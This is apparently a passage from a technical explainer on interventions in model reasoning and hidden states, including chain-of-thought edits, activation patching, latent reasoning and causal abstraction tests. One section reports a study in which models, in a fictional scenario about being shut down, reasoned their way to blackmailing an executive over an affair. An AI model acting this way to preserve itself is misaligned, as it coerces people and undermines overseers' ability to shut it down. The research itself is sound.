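Now suppose the model recomputes 17 × 4 in 30% of continuations and goes back to 68. (All the percentages in this example are invented.) The 70% of runs that keep the edit answer 418, and the rest answer 408. The average is 415, which no run gives, so a researcher should report the share of runs that give each answer.

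Longer reasoning gives the model more chances to recheck. If it has three independent chances to correct the edit, each with a 30% probability of success, the edit survives in 0.7³, or about 34%, of runs. Any run that keeps the mistake is still off by the full 10, whereas in a contracting loop the effect of a one-step patch gradually shrinks.

Other interventions on the same step give other results:

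| What the experimenter does | Final answer |
|---|---|
| Changes 68 to 78 once and deletes everything after it | 418 in 70% of runs, 408 in 30% |
| Also changes 68 to 78 every time the model writes it again | 418, unless the model switches to another method |
| Changes 68 to 78 but leaves "340 + 68 = 408" in place | Probably 408, copied from the text |
| Goes back to just before the step and resamples | Probably 408, since the model is likely to write 68 again |
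| Patches the hidden state at one token of "68" | Depends on what later tokens read from that state and which words it changes |

The first row is closest to a one-step patch and the second to a clamp. Neither matches exactly, because the edited text stays in the transcript in both cases. Even the second doesn't fully control the answer, since the model could compute 17 × 25 − 17 and never write 68.

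The effect of changing a step also depends on the surrounding text. *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?* (2025) describes tests that add small offsets to the numbers in one step, sometimes leaving the earlier steps intact and sometimes perturbing them too. A step may seem to do nothing when the earlier text is intact only because it repeats a number that the model can read elsewhere.

Early tests, from around 2023, mostly either cut the reasoning short and forced an answer or inserted handwritten mistakes. More recent studies resample many continuations, which shows what the model would go on to write.

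### Edits that wash out

Models that write out long reasoning often still reach the right answer after that reasoning is edited. Von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, took 600 maths problems that all nine of their models could solve. They altered each model's own reasoning at five points, from 10% to 90% of the way through, deleted everything after the edit and sampled eight continuations. Their edits included a wrong step, a false mathematical fact and an unrelated paragraph from Wikipedia. A model passed a problem if at least five of the eight continuations reached the right answer.

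Most models passed nearly every problem. In one comparison, with edits made 30% of the way through the reasoning, the pass rate was 65.3% for a model with 1.5 billion parameters, 94.0% for one with 8 billion and 99.3% for QwQ-32B. Earlier edits did more damage. But every model could already solve these problems, which favours recovery. Mistakes might persist more often on problems a model can barely solve.

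The models seem to recover by detecting that something is wrong. About 15% of sentences in unedited reasoning expressed doubt. That share rose sharply after most edits and returned to normal within about five sentences. On logic problems where the reasoning jumped early to an unrelated topic, adding "Wait" after the jump raised the pass rate by 20.5 percentage points.

Recovery also made the reasoning longer. With the Wikipedia paragraph, QwQ-32B wrote 167% more than it originally had. An experimenter who scored only the final answer would miss this, just as someone who measured the bathtub only after it had settled would miss the temporary rise in outflow.

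Paraphrasing the reasoning lowered accuracy more consistently than any other edit. The paraphrase kept the meaning but removed many of the expressions of doubt, and the models continued in the same confident style. A graph whose nodes are the contents of the steps predicts that this edit has no effect.

### Sentences that come back

Removing a sentence has a similar problem, because the model may write it again. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) measured how hard this is to prevent. They resampled the text from where the removed sentence had been. Whenever a sentence with a similar meaning appeared in the new text, they resampled again from there, and they counted the rounds until no such sentence appeared.

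One study tested four models in a fictional scenario in which an AI system learns that an executive plans to shut it down and is having an affair. It used 20 chains of thought per model that led to blackmail, and generated 100 continuations for each sentence. All types of sentence looked about equally important when a sentence was removed once. Planning sentences looked more important than the others when the study counted only runs in which the removed content never reappeared. Statements about self-preservation stopped reappearing after about one to four rounds of removal and had almost no effect on the outcome.

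The second measurement resembles a clamp, but it selects runs in which the model never returns to a plan for blackmail, instead of preventing the model from returning to one. Such runs are unlikely to end in blackmail, whatever the reason the model didn't return to the plan, so some of the apparent importance of planning may come from this selection.

Another experiment compared ways of inserting a sentence into the model's reasoning, such as one that expresses doubt or raises an ethical concern. Handwritten sentences, and sentences from other runs, barely changed the rate of blackmail. Sentences with a similar meaning that the model itself produced when resampled at that point changed it much more, in some cases eliminating blackmail. In maths, however, 32.3% of the model's own sentences had no visible effect on the text that followed, compared with 9.2% of handwritten ones. A weak response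 to a handwritten edit therefore doesn't show that the step is unimportant, although resampled edits don't always have a stronger effect.

Bogdan and colleagues studied 20 of a 14-billion-parameter model's solutions to hard maths problems, comparing 100 continuations with and without each sentence. Sentences that set a plan or reconsidered an earlier step tended to change the final answers more than sentences that did arithmetic. This makes sense if the plan largely determines the arithmetic, because the model can redo a deleted calculation as long as the plan is still there.

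A graph of partial results has no node for the decision to try another method. In one example, the model was asked how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It was heading towards 20, by multiplying five digits by four bits each. In its 13th sentence, it began converting the number to decimal instead, which eventually gave the right answer, 19. The accuracy of continuations rose sharply at that sentence, but the model still answered wrongly when forced to answer there, because it had not yet done the conversion.

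### How a hidden-state patch persists

A patch to a hidden state can affect later steps in two ways. Suppose a researcher replaces one token's residual stream after layer 10. Layers 11 and above then compute different keys and values for that token, and the model stores them, so every later token can attend to them. The patch can also change a word the model writes, and that word becomes part of the input to later steps.

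A researcher can separate the patch's effect through the text from its effect through the stored keys and values by copying the text into a fresh run without the patch. The model recomputes all the keys and values from the text, so any effect that remains must come from the text.

In a similar experiment, Macar and colleagues picked 40 multiple-choice questions on which a hint such as "a professor thinks the answer is B" made a model more likely to choose a wrong answer. For each question, they found reasoning that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They then moved the opening sentences of this reasoning to a prompt with no hint and sampled 100 continuations. The more sentences they moved, the more often the model gave the hinted answer, usually with no sudden jump. The written reasoning therefore carried the hint's influence, although no single sentence accounted for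 it.

Bogdan and colleagues tested the stored values more directly by preventing later tokens from attending to a chosen sentence, while keeping the later text fixed. This measures the sentence's direct effect, rather than the total effect that resampling measures. The average rank correlation between the two measures was only 0.20, or 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart.

### Patching reasoning into a direct answer

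In *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States*, Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas (2026) patched states from a run with written reasoning into a run that had to answer directly. For each of 1,319 school maths problems, they copied the state of one reasoning token at one layer to the last token of the direct-answer prompt, then let the model write freely. They repeated this for every reasoning token and about half the layers.

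| | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct with written reasoning | 84.6% | 89.2% |
| Correct with a direct answer | 8.7% | 19.8% |
| Problems that at least one patch solved | 99.5% | 99.7% |
| Success rate of patches at the worst and best layers | 18.2% to 32.7% | 24.4% to 35.3% |

The third row comes from a very large search, so it does not prove that the states contain the solution. In Llama, a 150-token solution gives about 2,400 patches to try. The last row is a better guide to what one patch does.

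In many successful cases, the patch seems to have restarted the written reasoning instead of supplying an answer. A patched Llama was right 62.5% of the time when it wrote out full reasoning, but 10.8% of the time when it gave only a final answer, which is little better than without a patch. Patches from verbs also succeeded more often than patches from the numbers used in calculations (41.8% against 13.2% in Llama). If the patched states mainly carried partial results, patches from the numbers should have done better.

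Patching Qwen worked best at its last layer. No layer comes after it, so a patch there can't change any stored keys or values and can affect only the next word. Since both runs always chose the most likely word, the patch made the answer begin with the word that came next in the reasoning run. That was enough for a success rate of 35.3%. The paper's control replaced successful patches with random vectors of the same size, and 20.7% of them still led to the right answer, but this doesn't isolate the effect of changing the first word. A control that changed only the first word of the answer would show how much the patched states add.

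The same patch can also look strong or weak depending on how long the loop runs afterwards. With a generous length limit, patching at the best single layer and position in the first quarter of the reasoning solved 80% of the problems, while no choice in a later quarter solved more than 24%. With fewer than 25 tokens, late positions did best, but only after a search over at least 50 choices.

### Are wrong answers harder to leave than right ones?

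*Hallucination as Trajectory Commitment* tested patches in both directions between correct and hallucinated runs of the same prompt. A model with 1.5 billion parameters completed 61 prompts 20 times each, and 27 of the prompts produced at least two correct and two hallucinated completions. For example, after "The capital of Myanmar is a city called", the model sometimes wrote Naypyidaw, which is correct, and sometimes Yangon. The correct and hallucinated runs usually diverged at the first generated word.

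At the most effective layer, patching one step from a wrong run into a correct run made the correct run go wrong in 87.5% of trials. Patching in the other direction corrected the wrong run in at most 33.3% of trials. At layer 20, patching four consecutive steps instead of one raised the correction rate from 12.5% to 33.3%. The paper interprets these results as a sign that hallucination is a stable state that is easy to enter and hard to leave.

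The evidence is too weak to support that conclusion. Each rate comes from 24 trials, so the rise from 12.5% to 33.3% is a change from three successes to eight. The same one-step patch at layer 20 also corrected 20.8% and 29.2% of runs in two other parts of the study. The best layers were picked from 28 because they had the largest measured effects, which exaggerates those effects.

Another weakness in the comparison between the two directions is that the paper compares the corruption rate with the accuracy of fresh, unpatched samples from the tested prompts, which was only 10.4%. The relevant baseline is how often unpatched runs end in a hallucination, which could be most of the time. Patches may push runs towards the model's usual answer, whether or not that answer is true. The tests also used short factual completions, so they don't show how a long chain of thought with room for self-correction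 would respond.

### Feeding back vectors instead of words

In a latent chain of thought, a model feeds its own hidden vector back in as the next input for a set number of steps, then answers. It doesn't sample words between steps, so there is no intermediate text to edit. The sequence still grows, and later positions can read the stored keys and values of earlier ones, unlike in a looped transformer that keeps only its current state.

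In *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, Liang and Pan (2026) studied CODI, a design in which a model learns from a version of itself that writes out its steps. It learns by matching that version's hidden state just before the answer. Their small model had six latent steps. Its task was to multiply a running value by the next input, add 1 and keep the remainder after dividing by 50. With inputs 3, 4 and 5, the intermediate value is 13 and the answer is 16.

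The researchers changed the second input, which corrupts the intermediate value, and then restored the state from the correct run at one position. Restoring it at the marker that opens the latent steps brought accuracy back to as much as 100%. Restoring it at the first latent step recovered about 80%, at the second about 70%, and at the later ones nothing. Yet the intermediate value was readable with the logit lens at all six. As with the aged states in a looped transformer, patching in a state with a readable value didn't necessarily change the answer.

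The latent steps may hold several copies of the value. When Liang and Pan stopped the answer position from reading any of the latent steps or their markers, accuracy fell to 3.8%. Letting it read just one of the first four steps restored most of the accuracy. The third and fourth steps can therefore supply the value, although restoring either one alone in a spoiled run had no effect. One explanation is that the answer position still read the wrong value from the first two steps, much as if one restatement in written reasoning had been corrected and the others left unchanged.

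The last input affected the answer by a different route. Restoring it at the latent steps recovered none of the lost accuracy, while restoring it at the answer position recovered all of it. Describing the computation as a chain from the inputs through the latent steps to the answer would therefore give the wrong effect for this input.

With four or more updates, the model didn't form a full chain of intermediate values either, and only the last one or two were readable. When the task used remainders after division by 41, a prime number, even these disappeared and accuracy dropped sharply.

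Liang and Pan explain this by how much information each update destroys. Modulo 50, multiplying by an input that shares a factor with 50 merges different values, so the model can discard what distinguished them. Only 20 of the 49 possible inputs avoid this, so the chance that four updates in a row preserve all the information is (20/49)⁴, or about 3%. Modulo 41, every update preserves all the information, and the answer depends on the whole history. The same pattern appeared in a second task that replaced arithmetic with tables of arbitrary functions, which supports the explanation.

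### When a graph over reasoning steps predicts an edit

A fixed graph works best when the model follows a set procedure and uses each written value without checking it. Zhu, Wang and Sui (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables*, trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters to write out long multiplication digit by digit. They changed one number, deleted everything after it and let the model finish. When they changed a carried digit from 2 to 4 in 8493 × 7, the model wrote 59471 instead of 59451, which is the result the procedure gives with the changed digit.

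The graph failed most often where the model had a shortcut. In 7967 × 1000, changing a carried digit from 0 to 9 altered the next digit as expected, but the model then ignored the altered digits and copied 7967 as the result. In the graph, the written digits determine the result, but the model had learned to skip them when multiplying by 1. Such interventions succeeded more often in a second task, finding the best path through a grid of numbers.

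A model that can answer correctly without written reasoning may still be affected by edits to that reasoning. In *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026), two versions of a model answered 98% and 99% of arithmetic problems correctly with no reasoning, but supplying reasoning still clearly affected their output.

A graph from partial results to the answer should predict the effect of editing a partial result if the model will use the edited value, won't recompute it, has no other copy or method to fall back on, and hasn't already determined its answer. Zhu and colleagues' model mostly met these conditions because its training gave it little opportunity to do otherwise. Models that reason at length and check their own work often don't meet them, especially on problems they can easily solve.

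Adding the chance of a recheck would improve the graph. In the 17 × 24 example, the graph would then predict 418 with probability 0.7 and 408 with probability 0.3. But researchers can't reliably estimate that chance by counting how often the model rechecks 17 × 4 in unedited runs, because an edit can itself prompt a recheck, as the jump in doubt after von Recum and colleagues' edits suggests. The chance may also depend on the edited value, since a model might accept 78 but reject 6,800.

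## How can a summary be tested before its predictions are trusted?

A summary can fit every ordinary run of a network and still mispredict the effect of a patch, so a useful test has to include patches. Interpretability researchers do this with causal abstraction, which compares the effect of an intervention on the network with the effect of the matching intervention on the summary. For a repeated computation, the hard part is deciding which interventions match.

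### Pairing interventions

Causal abstraction applies the earlier condition for an exact transformation. One map translates the network's states into values of the summary's variables, and another translates interventions on the network into interventions on the summary. The summary passes if intervening on the network and then translating the resulting state gives the same values as applying the translated intervention to the summary. The condition covers only the interventions the researcher permits.

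Geiger and colleagues give a rule for pairing a patch to the network with an intervention on the summary. They translate every network state in which the patched variables have their new values into a summary state. The patch has a match if the resulting states are exactly those in which certain summary variables have certain values.

Suppose the summary variable A stands for the pair a(1), a(2). Patching both copies of a fixes A, so that patch has a match. Patching only a(2) doesn't fix A, which could still be any pair that ends in the new value, so that patch has no match. The test leaves out patches without a match, so a summary can pass because the patches that would expose its errors were never tested.

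Geiger and colleagues also allow interventions that change part of a variable while its usual rule sets the rest. For example, setting the tens digit of 437 to 9 gives 497. Similarly, a researcher can change the entry for one iteration in a variable that stores the whole history.

### What a model of sorting can represent

Bubble sort, the earlier example, shows what each reduction loses. Within each sweep, Geiger and colleagues' full model has variables for the result of each comparison and the number being carried along the list. They first drop these variables, leaving only the successive lists. The two merges described earlier then combine the successive values at each list position into a history, and replace each history with the value at which it settles.

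The full model has no cycles, but the first merge creates them. *Neural Causal Abstractions* (Xia and Bareinboim, 2024) allows a modeller to merge variables, such as consumption and investment into GDP, only if no causal path leaves the group and returns to it. The copies of a list position break this rule because a number can affect its neighbour in one sweep and be affected by that neighbour in the next. After this merge, the histories constrain one another in both directions. The second merge leaves a model that maps an unsorted list to a sorted one.

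The table shows several edits to the list 3, 2, 1. Without edits, the list becomes 2, 1, 3 after one sweep and 1, 2, 3 after two. We assume the final model computes each sorted position directly from the input.

| Edit | Where the sort settles | Final model's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Change the 3 in the input to 5 | 1, 2, 5 | 1, 2, 5 |
| Skip the first swap of the first sweep | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2, 3 (no change) |
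| Overwrite the first entry with 5 once, after the first sweep | 1, 3, 5 | 1, 2, 3 if treated as no change, or 5, 2, 3 if treated as a do-operation |
| Hold the first entry at 0 from the second sweep on | 0, 2, 3 | 0, 2, 3 |
| Hold the first entry at 0 from the first sweep on | 0, 1, 3 | 0, 2, 3 |
| Hold the first entry at 5 from the first sweep on | 5, 5, 5 | 5, 2, 3 |

Skipping a swap for one step only leaves the numbers in a different order, which later sweeps correct. Overwriting an entry also lasts for only one step, but it destroys a number that no later sweep can restore.

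The two holds at 0 differ only in when they begin. The first sweep leaves a 2 in the first position, so a hold that starts at that point erases the 2, while a hold that starts one sweep later erases the 1. Unlike the final model, the model with whole histories can represent this difference, although it has no variable for a single comparison.

The final model is an exact abstraction of bubble sort if the only permitted interventions are changes to the input, but not if holds that start at any sweep are also permitted. Because the summary leaves out timing, a researcher has to record it in the list of permitted interventions.

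*Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (Lorenz and Tull, 2026) proposes a stricter test than the usual one, comparing individual mechanisms as well as the results of interventions. An equilibrium summary could pass the usual test and fail this one if it reached the right results through differently arranged equations.

### A test procedure

The procedure below is inferred from the theory and from experiments on looped networks, and is not an established protocol. Liang and colleagues carried out some of the steps, including patching in values from another run and from a later iteration.

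1. Specify the component, the token, the first and last iterations of the intervention, and the source of the new value. Write down the summary's prediction before running the experiment.
2. Replace a value with itself. This should change nothing, so any change points to a bug in the patching code. *Shared Weights, Selected Computations* (2026) includes this check in a study of a looped transformer.
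3. Run the unpatched network for extra iterations to see whether it settles. Then do the same with the clamp in place, because the network may settle in one case and not the other.
4. Patch for one iteration only, at an early, a middle and a late iteration.
5. Clamp the same component at the same value, starting from each of those iterations and continuing to the output.
6. Repeat the patches with donor values from the same iteration of another run, then from different iterations.
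7. Compare each result with the prediction for that kind of intervention. If the network has a single fixed point that attracts every state, the prediction for a one-step patch is no lasting change. The summary's do-operation gives the prediction for a clamp.
8. Report the error separately for each starting iteration and each duration.

The sixth step can also use the recipient run as its own donor. At a fixed point, the state is the same at every iteration, so the summary predicts that replacing it with the state from another iteration will have no effect. Liang and colleagues' fresh and aged states would fail this check, because they worked very differently even though they held the same entity.

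Donors also differ from recipients in ways the researcher doesn't intend to test. To address this, *When do stored facts become available in looped transformers?* uses some donors that differ as little as possible from the recipient outside the part of the state that identifies the entity. It also uses control patches that change a different part of the state, each rescaled to the size of the patch it is compared with.

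Some iterations may have no usable donors. In the same study, two of the three training runs had none at the sixth and last iteration. Researchers should report such gaps, since an average over the remaining iterations leaves them out.

### A partial test on Huginn

Wang and Reid ran an experiment on Huginn that resembles the fifth step but changed the input instead of an internal value. Huginn receives the encoded prompt at every iteration, and from a chosen iteration onwards they replaced it with the encoding of a prompt that differed by one word. An equilibrium summary predicts that the network will settle on the new prompt's answer. The network did so in all 30 tests, including those with the switch at iteration 12 of 16. The old answer faded within about two iterations, and the new one was near the top of the model's predictions within about four.

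They also weakened the encoded prompt instead of replacing it. Reducing it to a quarter of its normal strength or less changed the predicted next token for all eight test prompts, even when they reduced it only in the last four iterations. So Huginn constantly rebuilds its state from the prompt and retains little from earlier iterations.

This is good evidence for the summary's predictions about changes to the input, but it doesn't show what happens when someone clamps part of the state while the original prompt keeps coming in, because the prompt is still driving that part toward a different value.

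How long an edit must last also differs between networks. Wang and Reid's edits to Ouro's internal states had to continue through every remaining loop, because each loop tended to rebuild the original content. In Huginn, editing only the last couple of iterations was as effective as editing throughout. A researcher who patched only one iteration in the middle of the run could wrongly conclude that the edited content doesn't matter in either network.

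### Averages that hide failures

A summary of a large network is unlikely to match it exactly, so researchers usually measure how close it comes. In Geiger and colleagues' definition of approximate abstraction, the researcher chooses a measure of the difference between the summary's result and the network's, a probability for each intervention, and a statistic such as the average or the maximum.

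One of their examples shows that an average error can differ from the error in every individual case. It compares the last digit of a sum with the sum of the last digits. For 3 + 4 both are 7, but for 7 + 8 the first is 5 and the second is 15. The error is 10 for the 45% of pairs that carry a one and 0 for the other 55%, so the average over all pairs is 4.5.

Errors in a looped network can depend on timing in a similar way. Suppose b(t+1) = 0.8b(t) + a. With a = 1, b settles at 5. If a researcher clamps a at 2, the summary correctly gives a new settled value of 10, but the network stops after 16 updates:

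| Updates made with the clamp in place | 16 | 8 | 4 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| b at the output | 9.86 | 9.16 | 7.95 | 6.00 |
| Error of the summary | 0.14 | 0.84 | 2.05 | 4.00 |

The error averages about 1.2 over all 16 possible starting times, but it is much lower with clamping from the start and much higher with clamping only at the last update.

A common score is interchange intervention accuracy, the share of patches for which the network and the summary give the same output. If the donor and recipient have the same input, this score measures only ordinary accuracy, so including many such pairs can raise it without testing the summary's structure. *PLOT* (2026) notes that a high score supports the summary only on the tested pairs and doesn't establish an exact abstraction. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) describes the usual measure as agreement over a distribution of interventions,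 so the choice of distribution can determine the score.

One remedy is to average within groups first, then across groups with equal weight. If a summary is right for all 90 early clamps and wrong for all 10 late ones, its plain average accuracy is 90%, but its equal-weight average is 50%. *When do stored facts become available in looped transformers?* uses this method in one of its charts, where each point averages about 2,300 pairs of runs in 72 groups. An equal-weight average can still hide one bad group among 72, so the worst group's error should appear next to it, along with the number of tests in that group.

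Error bars should account for dependence between tests. *Shared Weights, Selected Computations* tested ten starting points on each of 512 graphs. The researchers resampled whole graphs to estimate uncertainty, because starting points on the same graph aren't independent. They also kept examples that the network got wrong. Tests that use only correct runs can't show how well a summary predicts the effects of patching incorrect ones.

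### When the map is too flexible

The tests above require knowing which part of the network's state corresponds to each summary variable, and researchers often have to search for it. Distributed alignment search does this by learning a reversible map that rewrites the state in new coordinates. Each training step patches some of these coordinates and adjusts the map so that the patched network matches the summary more closely.

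*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that this test is meaningless if the map can take any form, because under the paper's assumptions a suitable map then exists for any algorithm and any network that solves the task. The main assumptions are that different inputs produce different internal states, and that for any given output, each layer has a state that produces it. Each state then identifies its input, so a sufficiently complicated map can compute the algorithm's answer and select a state that produces it. The theorem covers algorithms without cycles, so it doesn't directly apply to a summary that contains a loop.

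They found the same problem in experiments. One task was to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to". The proposed algorithm had an internal variable for the order of the names. With a flexible nonlinear map, untrained language models with random weights matched this algorithm on 100% of patches. Linear maps came close to a perfect match only in the fully trained model.

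Sutter and colleagues suggest restricting the map to linear functions if there is reason to think the network stores the relevant information linearly. Otherwise, researchers have to weigh the map's accuracy against its complexity, and Sutter and colleagues offer no principled way to do this. They also recommend testing whether the map generalizes. The map's accuracy was low when the test sentences used names that had not appeared in training.

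For a looped network, researchers could extend this by learning one map for all iterations and testing it on iterations left out of training. A separate map for each iteration would have more freedom to fit the results. Measurements by Wang and Reid suggest that a shared map is reasonable for Huginn. Wang and Reid fitted linear maps from earlier states to the states at iterations 8 and 12. Maps from the two sets that covered the same number of steps were nearly identical, with a cosine similarity of 0.9991, where 1 means they differ only in scale.

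### Spurious pathways

Even linear maps can produce false matches. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) describe maps that join two unrelated directions in the state, one that separates the inputs by some property and another that changes the output.

For example, suppose a state consists of two numbers, g and n. The network sets g to −1 for "the man" and 1 for "the woman", but later layers don't use g. They produce a plural verb if n is positive and a singular one if it is negative, and n is −1 for both phrases. Suppose a researcher instead describes the state with u = g and w = n − g, so that w is 0 for "the man" and −2 for "the woman". Copying u = 1 from the "woman" run into the "man" run while keeping w fixed makes n = w + u = 1, which gives a plural verb. Copying u = −1 in the other direction makes n = −3, which gives a singular verb. Both patches support the false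 rule that women take plural verbs.

This false rule is easy to reject because the unpatched network writes singular verbs for both phrases, but a plausible rule is harder to reject. The researchers tested whether Llama 3.1 8B has a variable for carrying a one in two-digit addition. In 27 + 64 = 91, removing the carry should change the answer to 81. Maps that only rotated the state couldn't produce such changes reliably. Adding a linear map on two of the rotated coordinates produced them with high accuracy, which looked like evidence for a carry variable.

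Two further checks suggested that the pathway was spurious. In the first, the researchers moved the state to many points across the plane of those two coordinates and recorded the answers. One direction separated sums with a carry from sums without one, while moving the state along a perpendicular direction raised or lowered the answer by 10. If the feature were genuine, each group of inputs should already lie in the region that produces its own output.

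Second, they removed both coordinates. Accuracy on addition fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%, and removing random pairs of coordinates left it at about 99.1%. The model therefore hardly needed the two coordinates for addition. Sutter and colleagues caution that later layers might have compensated for the removal, and that Llama could still represent the carry in a nonlinear form. They want researchers to check each apparent pathway this way, but they don't advise giving up more flexible maps.

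In a loop, removing a feature at one iteration may have little effect because the next iteration rebuilds it, so the feature should also be removed at every later iteration, up to the output. Removing too few directions can also make the removal check miss an effect. In one of Wang and Reid's experiments, removing a single direction seemed to have no effect, but removing ten had one.
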